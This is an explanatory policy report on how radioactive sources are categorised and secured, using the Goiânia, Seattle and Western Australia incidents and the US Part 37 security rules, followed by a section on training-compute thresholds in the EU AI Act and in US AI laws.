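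The bigger problem is that the ratio leaves out the blue glow and the solubility of the cesium chloride, which the IAEA concluded had shaped the accident. Without them, it thought, events might have resembled a 1983 accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, which involved cobalt-60 and caused "little contamination and no deaths". The Juárez source held roughly 450 curies, which gives a ratio of about 550, close to Goiânia's. Foundries melted some of the cobalt into reinforcing bars that builders used in houses, so "little contamination" is an understatement, but nobody in Juárez painted themselves with cobalt or ate it.

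The niece handled fragments of the Goiânia source during a meal and took in an estimated 1 billion becquerels. That was less than 2 milligrams of the material and a hundredth of the D-value, so a separate source of that size would be on the boundary between Categories 4 and 5. Her estimated dose, including radiation from outside her body, was 6 gray. The D-value scenarios include people swallowing material from a dispersed source, but you can't tell from the ratio how much anyone will take in. People in Goiânia ate with contaminated hands because they didn't know what the powder was.

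In the United States the ratio decides the category. The NRC does not assign categories by type of device, according to the National Academies' study *Radioactive Sources* (2021), so the Goiânia source would be in Category 2. The practical difference would be limited, because federal security rules cover both Category 1 and Category 2.

A higher category alone wouldn't have prevented the accident either. The clinic's license already contained the right condition, but the regulator didn't know the clinic had broken it. A category helps only if it leads someone to check that the source is still where it should be.

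### Seattle: small doses and a large bill

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, pays to remove cesium irradiators from hospitals and universities so that nobody can steal the cesium for a "dirty bomb", which would spread radioactive material with explosives. On 2 May 2019 a contractor, International Isotopes, was removing one from a University of Washington research building in downtown Seattle. The irradiator contained about 2,900 curies of cesium chloride. A worker 30 centimeters from the bare source would have reached the annual dose limit in less than two seconds.

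The Department of Energy's *Sealed Source Recovery at the University of Washington* (2020) reports that the contractor planned to remove the capsule from its aluminum and tungsten holder on site, inside a portable steel box with walls a foot thick. The box blocked radiation but could not contain dust. Workers ground down a locking pin, but the holder still wouldn't unscrew. They then cut around it with a high-speed saw, where they believed they would hit only the threaded part of the rod, and cut into the capsule several times. The cesium chloride had probably turned to a powder like talc, and a small amount escaped.

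The contractor had never listed a breach of the capsule as a possible hazard. The organizations that were supposed to oversee the work relied on the contractor's NRC license as a sign that the work would be safe. The investigators, who came from the NNSA and the company that had hired the contractor, concluded that the accident was preventable and that the workers could have removed the source without taking it out of its holder.

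NNSA's *The 2019 Sealed Source Recovery Incident at the University of Washington*, a presentation to a National Academies committee, reports that 13 people were contaminated, 11 of them internally. Ten went to the hospital and were later released, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). Campus Alert Archive repeats a Seattle Times comparison of the exposure to a CT scan. This comparison is rougher evidence than a measured dose, but it is consistent with the absence of reported injuries.

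The building fared much worse. CBRNE Central reports contamination on all seven floors. It also says 2,900 curies escaped, but that was the activity of the whole source. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out, and the accident disrupted over 80 research programs. The NNSA had spent or committed $36 million and expected to need another $30 million to $36 million, for a total of $66 million to $72 million. That total excludes the damage to research, which the agency put at tens of millions of dollars.

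The source's category matched the harm it could have done. The Department of Energy called the accident a "near miss" because almost all of the cesium stayed in the capsule. The small amount that escaped caused the loss, and the IAEA's method would rank that amount low. Even 1 percent of the source would have been only about 1 TBq, and the IAEA expects dispersed cesium to cause severe injuries only at about 20 TBq or more.

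Adding cancer to the scale would hardly have changed the result. If each of the 13 people received 10 mSv, a typical dose from a CT scan, their combined dose was 13 person-rem. At the NRC's example price of $5,200 per person-rem, that comes to about $68,000, roughly a thousandth of the clean-up bill. The clean-up prevented further doses to people who would have used the building, so its benefit was greater than this figure. But a scale that counted only health effects would have left out most of what the university and the government lost.

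The accident also didn't initially meet the Energy Department's own criteria for a formal investigation. The department held one largely because of the likely public interest and the estimated cost of the clean-up.

The ratio also gave no way to tell a risky removal from a routine one. Of the roughly 300 cesium irradiators the program had removed, about 80 percent left the building intact, in a shipping container, with the source still inside. Only about 2 percent required cutting or similar changes to the source assembly. After the accident, the NNSA continued the simple removals but paused the more complex ones, delaying 39.

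### Western Australia: a long search for a small capsule

In January 2023 the mining company Rio Tinto sent an iron ore density gauge by road from its Gudai-Darri mine to Perth. Workers packed the gauge on 10 January, and it reached Perth on the 16th. When someone unpacked it on the 25th, it had broken apart and its cesium capsule was missing (Michigan Public, 2023).

The capsule was 8 millimeters high and 6 wide, and could have been anywhere along 1,400 kilometers of road. Emergency services searched the route for a week. On 1 February a vehicle with radiation detectors detected it while traveling at 70 kilometers an hour, according to Kitco's *Lost radioactive capsule found in Australian Outback after huge search* (2023). The capsule lay two meters from the edge of the highway, far from any community. Officials thought nobody had been exposed and said there was no permanent contamination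 at the site (TimesLIVE, *Australia's radioactive capsule to be moved to storage as investigation starts*, 2023).

Nuclear Engineering International gives the capsule's activity as 19 billion becquerels, or 0.019 TBq. That puts it well inside Category 4, whose sources the IAEA considers very unlikely to injure anyone permanently. The agency also suggests using the categories to decide which lost sources to look for first, which would make this capsule a low priority.

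The authorities did not exaggerate the danger at a distance. In WA Health's *Radioactive capsule found in Pilbara* (2023), the state's chief health officer compared spending an hour one meter from the capsule to having ten X-rays. The dose for that hour would be about 1.7 milligray, based on the dose rate per becquerel in the IAEA's Goiânia report. A driver passing the capsule would have received almost no radiation.

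The capsule would have been much more dangerous to someone who picked it up. Dose rate varies inversely with the square of distance, so at two centimeters it would have been 2,500 times higher than at one meter, or about 4 gray an hour. If someone had carried the capsule in a pocket, tissue two centimeters away could have received 25 gray, the IAEA's reference dose for severe soft-tissue injury, in about six hours. This estimate ignores the little shielding that flesh provides. The reassuring description of Category 4 therefore depends heavily on people not keeping the source close to them for long. Someone might pocket a shiny piece of metal found by a road, and the men in Goiânia kept a far more dangerous object for days.

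The danger would also have been long-lasting, because the cesium has a half-life of 30 years and would have taken more than 600 years to decay to the international exemption level of 10,000 becquerels.

On the other hand, the capsule was unlikely to contaminate much. Its cesium was bound in a ceramic, which does not dissolve or crumble the way the cesium chloride in Goiânia and Seattle could. The likely victims were whoever found it and perhaps their family, or people at a scrapyard if the capsule ended up there. The chance of anyone finding it in such empty country was small.

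The search was large for a Category 4 source, but on balance it was reasonable, because at the start nobody knew whether the capsule had fallen out in the desert or in a suburb of Perth. The effort depended on the length of the road and the size of the capsule, neither of which affects its category. A source ten times as strong would have been more dangerous but also easier to detect, so it might have taken less work to find.

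American rules also treat such a loss seriously. The capsule held about 510 millicuries, more than 50 times the level at which the NRC requires companies to register a cesium gauge. A company that lost it where the public might be exposed would have to call the agency immediately.

The loss could have been caught earlier and with less effort. The package sat in Perth for nine days before anyone opened it. A radiation meter reading on arrival would probably have revealed the loss on 16 January, and better packing might have prevented it.

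### Whether to count economic harm

The ratio is a good guide to the danger for people close to an unshielded source. The Goiânia source was strong enough to kill people, and it did, while the Australian capsule could have injured only someone who kept it close for hours. The ratio is much worse at predicting how far material will spread or how much the clean-up will cost, and the National Academies want the scale to cover those too.

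A National Academies committee recommended in 2021 that the IAEA and the NRC "consider reframing" the categories to account for later cancers and economic and social effects, and then change their security and tracking rules to match. It argued that a system based solely on severe injury "may" protect society inadequately, because small releases, with doses too low to cause radiation sickness, can still do serious and lasting economic damage. The National Academies' press release, *Use of Radioactive Materials in Commercial Applications Has Increased by 30 Percent* (2021), went further, saying that the NRC's system "fails to adequately protect society" and needs an overhaul. The committee's more cautious wording is closer to what its evidence supports.

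Part of that evidence comes from models of dirty bombs. The National Academies report that US government studies estimate billions of dollars in damage from a bomb with either a Category 1 or a Category 3 source. If those estimates are right, a source with a hundredth of the activity could still cause damage on the same broad scale, and the category would be a poor guide to the cost. Nobody has carried out such an attack, so these estimates deserve less weight than the Seattle accounts.

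The committee also disputed the IAEA's reason for leaving out cancer. The agency assumes that sources in higher categories carry more cancer risk anyway. That holds for people near the source, but a release can give small doses to many more people farther away, none of whom would count as injured.

The IAEA has a better case for leaving out economic harm, because clean-up costs vary between countries and it had no accepted way to compare them.

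The Goiânia accident supports this reasoning. Under political and public pressure, the Brazilian authorities evacuated houses at about a tenth of the lowest radiation level at which international bodies advised acting. The IAEA attributed the large volume of waste directly to these strict limits. With looser limits, the same source would have cost less to clean up. A category based on cost would therefore partly measure how cautious a government is. The cost would also depend on whether the material landed on a research hospital or a field.

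The committee also did not offer a formula to replace the D-value or say where the new category boundaries should go. Any formula that gave a large weight to cost would move many sources into higher categories, and their owners would have to pay for more security. Someone would need to show that the losses avoided justified that expense.

Still, the IAEA's reasons only justify leaving economic costs out of the table. They don't explain why cesium chloride and ceramic cesium should have the same D-value, since cesium chloride's solubility in water doesn't vary by country. A regulator could rank sources by how easily they spread without estimating economic costs. In 1988 the IAEA itself recommended that regulators consider a source's physical and chemical properties when licensing its manufacture, and its current guide lets them consider chemical form when assigning a category. But the guide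 leaves this to each regulator's judgment, and regulators that use only the ratio, such as the NRC, don't make the adjustment.

IAEA officials told the committee that they had no plans to re-evaluate the categories. The more direct remedy is to stop using the most easily spread material, cesium chloride, and the National Academies repeated their 2008 recommendation to eliminate it from commercial use. X-ray machines can already replace it for irradiating blood. The committee found no obvious substitute for it in calibrating radiation instruments, and nobody working on one.

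## Security rules at Category 2 and the dispute over Category 3

In the United States, the IAEA's categories also determine which owners must take special measures against theft. Owners of Category 1 and 2 sources must vet staff, monitor the sources continuously and report each transfer to a national database. Owners of sources just below Category 2 follow the ordinary terms of a license. Federal auditors and the NRC have argued for more than a decade about whether the rules for sources below Category 2 are strict enough.

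### How a safety scale became a security line

Before the September 2001 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required licensees to lock up or watch their radioactive sources, mainly to prevent accidental exposure. After the attacks, officials feared that terrorists would steal a source for a dirty bomb, and the NRC ordered hospitals and companies with large sources to improve their physical security and control who could reach them. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts this history. In March 2013, the NRC's *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013) made the orders a permanent regulation, 10 CFR Part 37.

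The thresholds came from the IAEA's Code of Conduct, according to *10 CFR Part 37*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page on the rule. Using them was convenient because the IAEA had already done the calculations and other governments were adopting the same numbers. But the IAEA had based those numbers on severe injuries and left out clean-up costs.

Appendix A of Part 37, which FindLaw reproduces, lists 16 materials. Five of them are:

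| Material | Category 1 starts at | Category 2 starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Americium-241 | 60 TBq (1,620 Ci) | 0.6 TBq (16.2 Ci) |
| Cobalt-60 | 30 TBq (810 Ci) | 0.3 TBq (8.1 Ci) |
| Cesium-137 | 100 TBq (2,700 Ci) | 1 TBq (27 Ci) |
| Iridium-192 | 80 TBq (2,160 Ci) | 0.8 TBq (21.6 Ci) |
| Strontium-90 | 1,000 TBq (27,000 Ci) | 10 TBq (270 Ci) |

The Category 2 threshold for americium, 0.6 TBq, is about the amount in 16 million smoke detectors. Because the NRC classifies sources by activity alone, a 20-curie americium probe for oil wells is in Category 2 in the United States, although the IAEA assigns such probes to Category 3. A 16-curie probe would be below the Category 2 threshold.

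### What Part 37 requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) estimates that about 960 licensees are subject to Part 37, including radiography companies, manufacturers, and hospitals with blood irradiators. Around 260 of the 960 may hold Category 1 quantities, and the other 700 may hold only Category 2. Agreement States license about 780 of the 960.

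Each licensee names a reviewing official, who must first pass a background investigation. That official decides which employees are trustworthy and reliable enough to be near the material without an escort. The investigation includes fingerprinting and an FBI criminal history check, and the licensee must repeat it every ten years.

The licensee must keep the material in a security zone and be able to detect, assess and respond to any unauthorized entry at all times, even if the power fails. It must immediately detect any attempt to remove Category 1 material, and confirm at least once a week that Category 2 material is still there. The licensee must also contact the local police every year so that they know the layout of the site and both sides agree on what will happen if an alarm goes off.

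A separate group of sections, listed in eCFR under "Physical Protection in Transit", covers shipments. A company shipping a Category 1 quantity must notify the states along the route in advance and track a road shipment from a control center. For Category 2, the shipper and the recipient agree on a latest arrival time, so that someone starts looking promptly if the package is late.

Before transferring a Category 1 or 2 quantity, the seller must check the buyer's license, either through the NRC's License Verification System or directly with the regulator that issued it. The verification system draws on a database of licenses and on the National Source Tracking System, which records when each Category 1 or 2 source is made, transferred, received, taken apart or disposed of. Companies have until the end of the next business day to report these events, so the tracking system records who should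 have each source but does not follow its movements live.

The tracking system doesn't cover Category 3. A seller of Category 3 material must take steps to confirm that the buyer has a license, but doesn't have to check with the regulator. Category 3 licensees must keep their sources secure, count them and submit to inspections, but Part 37's background checks and alarm requirements don't apply to them.

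### The case for wider controls

Part of GAO's case is that Category 3 sources can add up to a Category 2 quantity. Category 3 runs from one to ten times the D-value, so two sources in its upper half are enough. Part 37 requires sources to be counted together only if someone could reach them all by breaching a single physical barrier. In 2014 GAO reported that some companies stored several Category 3 sources in one area, and that the total reached Category 2 or even Category 1, but the sources weren't counted together because each was locked away separately.

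GAO asked the NRC to reconsider this definition. The NRC did so in 2016 and kept the definition, and GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented because it had asked only for a review. In 2019 GAO asked for extra security wherever the americium-241 at a single facility adds up to a Category 2 quantity, and the NRC refused. Separate locks slow down an outsider, but they don't replace vetting the employees who hold the keys, which is one of the duties these companies avoid.

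GAO's other argument concerns contamination. In studies from 2017 and 2018, Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a dirty bomb with a Category 1 or Category 3 quantity could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that radiation from a bomb with material from any of the top three categories would be unlikely to kill anyone directly. An expert panel convened by GAO saw limited value in judging dirty bombs by early deaths and severe injuries, because even a large source would probably cause few of either.

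This also weakens the NRC's case for the existing threshold. If Part 37 is meant to prevent dirty bombs, and dirty bombs mostly do economic damage, then injuries are the wrong basis for the threshold.

The Seattle accident supports GAO's concern about small amounts. GAO puts the leak at about 1.25 curies of cesium-137, a Category 4 quantity, and the eventual cost at $156 million, more than double the NNSA's earlier estimate. But the accident also exposes a weakness in GAO's position, because if contamination costs alone decided which sources needed guarding, the line would fall below Category 3. GAO says it hasn't specifically reviewed security for Categories 4 and 5, and it doesn't propose a threshold based on cost.

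GAO also cites 4,356 nuclear materials events that the NRC reported from 2013 through 2023, only some of which involved lost or stolen sources.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

The NRC answers that an attack is unlikely and that its present rules are sufficient. It told GAO in 2019 that it had found no significant gap in the security of Category 3 sources. It has also pointed to a federal task force on source security, which concluded in 2022 that agencies were already dealing with any significant gaps. GAO was not persuaded, noting that the NRC chairs the task force and that the task force has reached the same conclusion in every report since 2006.

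On its page responding to the 2019 audit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says GAO "assumed" the $30 billion in damage and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. Those deaths would not count under the IAEA's method.

Opponents of wider controls also object to the burden of new rules, which could reach thousands of users, many of them small businesses. The NRC estimates that refresher training, only one of the Part 37 requirements, costs current licensees $10.1 million a year, or about $10,500 each.

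In 2016 the Commission told its staff to re-evaluate the protection of Category 3 sources, and the staff set up a working group, according to the National Law Review. The staff reported in August 2017 that the risk did not justify tracking Category 3 sources or requiring sellers to verify buyers' licenses with a regulator. Adding the sources and licenses to the national databases would have cost about $11 million initially and $1.7 million a year after that, in 2023 dollars.

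GAO objected that the staff had estimated the costs without putting a value on the benefits. GAO calculates the cost at about $27 million over ten years, roughly a thousandth of the damage Sandia predicted from one attack. Tracking would therefore pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an attack during the decade by only a tenth of a percentage point. Neither GAO nor the NRC's staff estimates how much tracking would reduce that chance, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the benefits would exceed the cost.

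The objection about burden is strongest against extending all of Part 37 to Category 3, because alarms, vetting and annual training are expensive for a company with one gauge. It is much weaker against license verification, which requires a seller to make one inquiry before shipping a dangerous source, so GAO has the better argument on that measure.

### License verification and the tied vote

In a July 2016 notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) listed seven rulemakings it was dropping. One of them, on its docket since 2008, would have expanded the tracking system. That same month, GAO recommended tracking Category 3 sources.

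GAO's investigations in 2016 and 2022 found that the licensing system for Category 3 material was vulnerable to deception. In 2019 the NRC made one of the main changes GAO had proposed after the 2016 investigation, updating its guidance on visiting unknown applicants before granting a license. The updated guidance includes questions about whether these applicants can keep the material secure.

License verification nearly became a rule. In December 2021 the Commission told its staff to write one, overriding their 2017 advice. A year later Dorman (2022) submitted the staff's draft in *Proposed Rule*. It would have required anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity to check the buyer's license through the verification system or with the issuing authority. It would also have allowed devices containing that much material to be transferred only to holders of a specific license, so new owners of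 the largest gauges could not have relied on the general license.

The Commission split 2–2 on the proposal, with one of its five seats vacant. In his written vote, *Response Sheet*, Commissioner Crowell approved the proposal because it addressed existing vulnerabilities, including those GAO had identified. In March 2024 the Commission declared itself "unable to reach a decision", and the following month the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) ended the rulemaking before the public could comment on the text. The NRC had earlier agreed with GAO that the problem called for timely action.

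According to the status notes on GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the NRC had taken no further action on mandatory verification as of March 2026. It had also postponed work on making licenses harder to forge so that it could modernize the verification system first. It now expects to finish that work in the first three months of 2027.

GAO has asked Congress to require both tracking and verification for Category 3. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), released in July, reports that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations that GAO ranked as most urgent in May 2025. The report still lists the security of sources as an area needing attention.

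### The April 2026 proposal

While GAO was asking for more security for quantities below the Category 2 threshold, the NRC proposed to relax its security requirements for quantities above it. The proposal, published on 9 April 2026 as 91 FR 17893, also stems from Executive Order 14300. It would change what licensees have to do but not the thresholds.

| Present requirement | Proposed change | Estimated saving over ten years |
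|---|---|---|
| Refresher security training every year | Every three years, and after significant changes | $70.9 million |
| Weekly check that Category 2 material is present | Removed | $32.1 million |
| New background investigation every ten years | Removed | $5.4 million |
| Regular testing and maintenance of alarms and other security equipment | Removed | $1.7 million |
| Yearly coordination with local police | Every three years, and after changes that make the material more vulnerable | $1.2 million |
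| Disabling a parked vehicle by some means other than taking the key | Taking the key would be enough | $0.5 million |
| Sending the regulator a certificate that the reviewing official is trustworthy | The licensee would still certify the official but not send the certificate | $0.02 million |

The proposal would also drop a separate requirement for continuous and backup communications. In total, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects savings of $111.7 million over ten years, nearly all for licensees. The analysis does not estimate the value of any security that might be lost. GAO had made a similar complaint about the staff's 2017 study.

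Some of the changes are easy to defend. Most modern vehicles won't start without a chip in the key, so taking the key away now immobilizes the vehicle, as a steering-wheel lock used to. The regulators receive only about 11 certificates a year, and inspectors would still check that licensees had vetted their reviewing officials.

The NRC's reasoning on weekly checks is less convincing. It says companies use many Category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, every day and would notice if one were missing. But the present rule already counts use as verification, so a company that uses its source daily spends little time on weekly checks, and the NRC's estimate of an hour a week for each of the 700 licensees is probably too high. The NRC's reason also doesn't apply to a source that sits in storage for months, which does need a separate check.

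The agency also says no licensee has withdrawn anyone's access because of what a ten-year reinvestigation found. That is relevant evidence, but the requirement dates only from 2013, so many employees can have had only one reinvestigation. The NRC adds that reviewing officials may withdraw access whenever they learn something new, but without reinvestigations they would have one less way to learn it.

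These two changes matter because the weekly checks were originally meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. Officials at the NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that insiders are a continuing concern. In April 2019 an employee of an Arizona company stole three sources and intended to release the material in public. NRC officials say such incidents are rare.

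As for alarms, the NRC argues that licensees must be able to detect intruders anyway, and that faults will show up in normal operation. Some will, but a failed sensor can look the same as a working one until somebody breaks in. The agency estimates that testing takes each licensee about two hours a year, which is little time to spend on finding such failures.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed 32 days for comments. The NRC's *60-Day Extension to Review Proposed Regulation* (2026) records a request for more time from Patrick Mulligan, who chairs the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, an association of the officials who run state radiation programs. The states had an interest in the rule because they license about four-fifths of the companies and hospitals affected. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the comment period as having closed on 11 May, the original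 deadline.

In March, before the proposal came out, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 26 November 2026 as the date for the final rule. By 1 September, the expected date had moved to 31 March 2027. A broader proposal on materials licensing, published on 24 June, also covers Part 37, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026). Its final version is due on 2 February 2027, so the security rules could change twice in two months. Until the rules change, licensees must continue the weekly checks, annual training and ten-year reinvestigations.

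## Training compute thresholds in AI law

In 2023, the European Union and the United States sought to identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each one. They set their thresholds close to the totals for the largest models of the time, and nobody has calculated an equivalent of the D-value for AI.

### Estimating training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

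training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use.

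Another way to estimate training compute is to count the chips and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, or about three months at 40 percent of the rated speed, which is more realistic for a large training run. The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in the annexes to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

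*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a regulator can check a developer's figure by comparing the two results. But regulators still depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical check on reported compute.

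Regulators also have to decide which operations count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model with fine-tuning and other methods. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used in all work meant to enhance the model before release, including generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training compute, and fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent more.

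That percentage is now out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and the later stages made up 15 percent of the total, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would exceed the EU threshold only if the later stages were counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation that directly contributes to the final parameters, with specific exclusions.

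### The EU line at 10²⁵

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU classifies such a model as posing systemic risk because its reach or its possible effects on health, safety or fundamental rights could significantly affect the European market.

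The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³, above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose if the model can generate language, images or video. The guidelines are not legally binding, and either threshold can have exceptions.

| Training compute | Usual classification | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None of the duties for general-purpose models |
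| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | General-purpose model | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and misuse |

The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the upper threshold or the provider learns that it will. A provider can often know this before training starts, because it has already planned the number of parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues propose requiring the notice once the provider commits resources to pre-training.

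The provider can use its notice to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the decision before doing any safety work risks breaching them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore determines who has to act first. The provider has to argue for excluding a model above it, while the Commission has to notice a model below it and argue for including it.

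These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

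### Modified and open-source models

Thousands of companies adapt models that someone else trained. The Commission treats one of these companies as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is itself above the systemic-risk threshold.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it must use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).

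A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The Commission wanted a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without a heavy burden. But a third of the original compute is a poor test of how much a modification changes a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable using a few percent of the original compute, without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

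The Act also exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documents for the authorities, preparing documents for companies that build on their models and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and architecture and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

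The exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the compute threshold, so it cannot qualify unless Meta rebuts the presumption. The 70-billion-parameter version would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train if trained on the same number of tokens, which is below the threshold. It could qualify if its license were open enough, but that is doubtful because Meta restricts some uses.

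Publishing a model gives regulators much of the documentation they would otherwise have to request, so it makes sense to exempt small published models from paperwork. But publication does not reduce the harm a dangerous model could do, so the EU is right to end the exemption where it presumes systemic risk, although the exemption then shares the weakness of the compute threshold.

### The federal order and the state laws

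In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the American threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes. These models are usually much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

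The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had sufficiently fast networks. A cluster at that limit would take about 12 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and there is now no federal compute threshold of this kind for AI developers.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually reach small companies. The legislature added a second condition, that the training compute must have cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks.

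States including California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

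New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had two tests, 10²⁶ operations and a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to the California law and replaced the cost test with a revenue test of $500 million.

The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is an odd measure of who can afford safety work. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a very large model and still avoid the heavier duties.

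### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, but they do not claim that it measures danger. They say evaluations of what each model can do should then determine the safeguards.

Training compute suits a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Regulators can't test a model's capabilities until it exists or count its users until it is released. The estimate costs little to make, and the company that owns the data center can help verify it without seeing trade secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

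Compute is also linked to performance through scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. The link to particular skills is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from the way tests are scored. Either way, a compute figure can suggest that a model is worth testing, but it doesn't show what the tests will find.

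Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, similarly conclude that compute is the best available proxy before release, and they suggest using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study adds technical detail, but it is not fully independent support because Heim is one of its authors. It also does not represent the Commission's position.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a practical case for thresholds. It argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly help anyone build a biological weapon. Large companies could pay for these tests, but many startups could not.

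### Objections to compute as a proxy

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. How people use a model after training matters too.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents the regulations and overlooks what a threshold is for. Under the AI Act and the 2023 order, crossing the compute threshold led mainly to notices, tests and security measures, and neither banned a model because of its compute.

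This is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing, and in the EU can ask for an exception. The answer is weaker for the complaint that the thresholds miss dangerous models, because those models may never get the tests that would reveal the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

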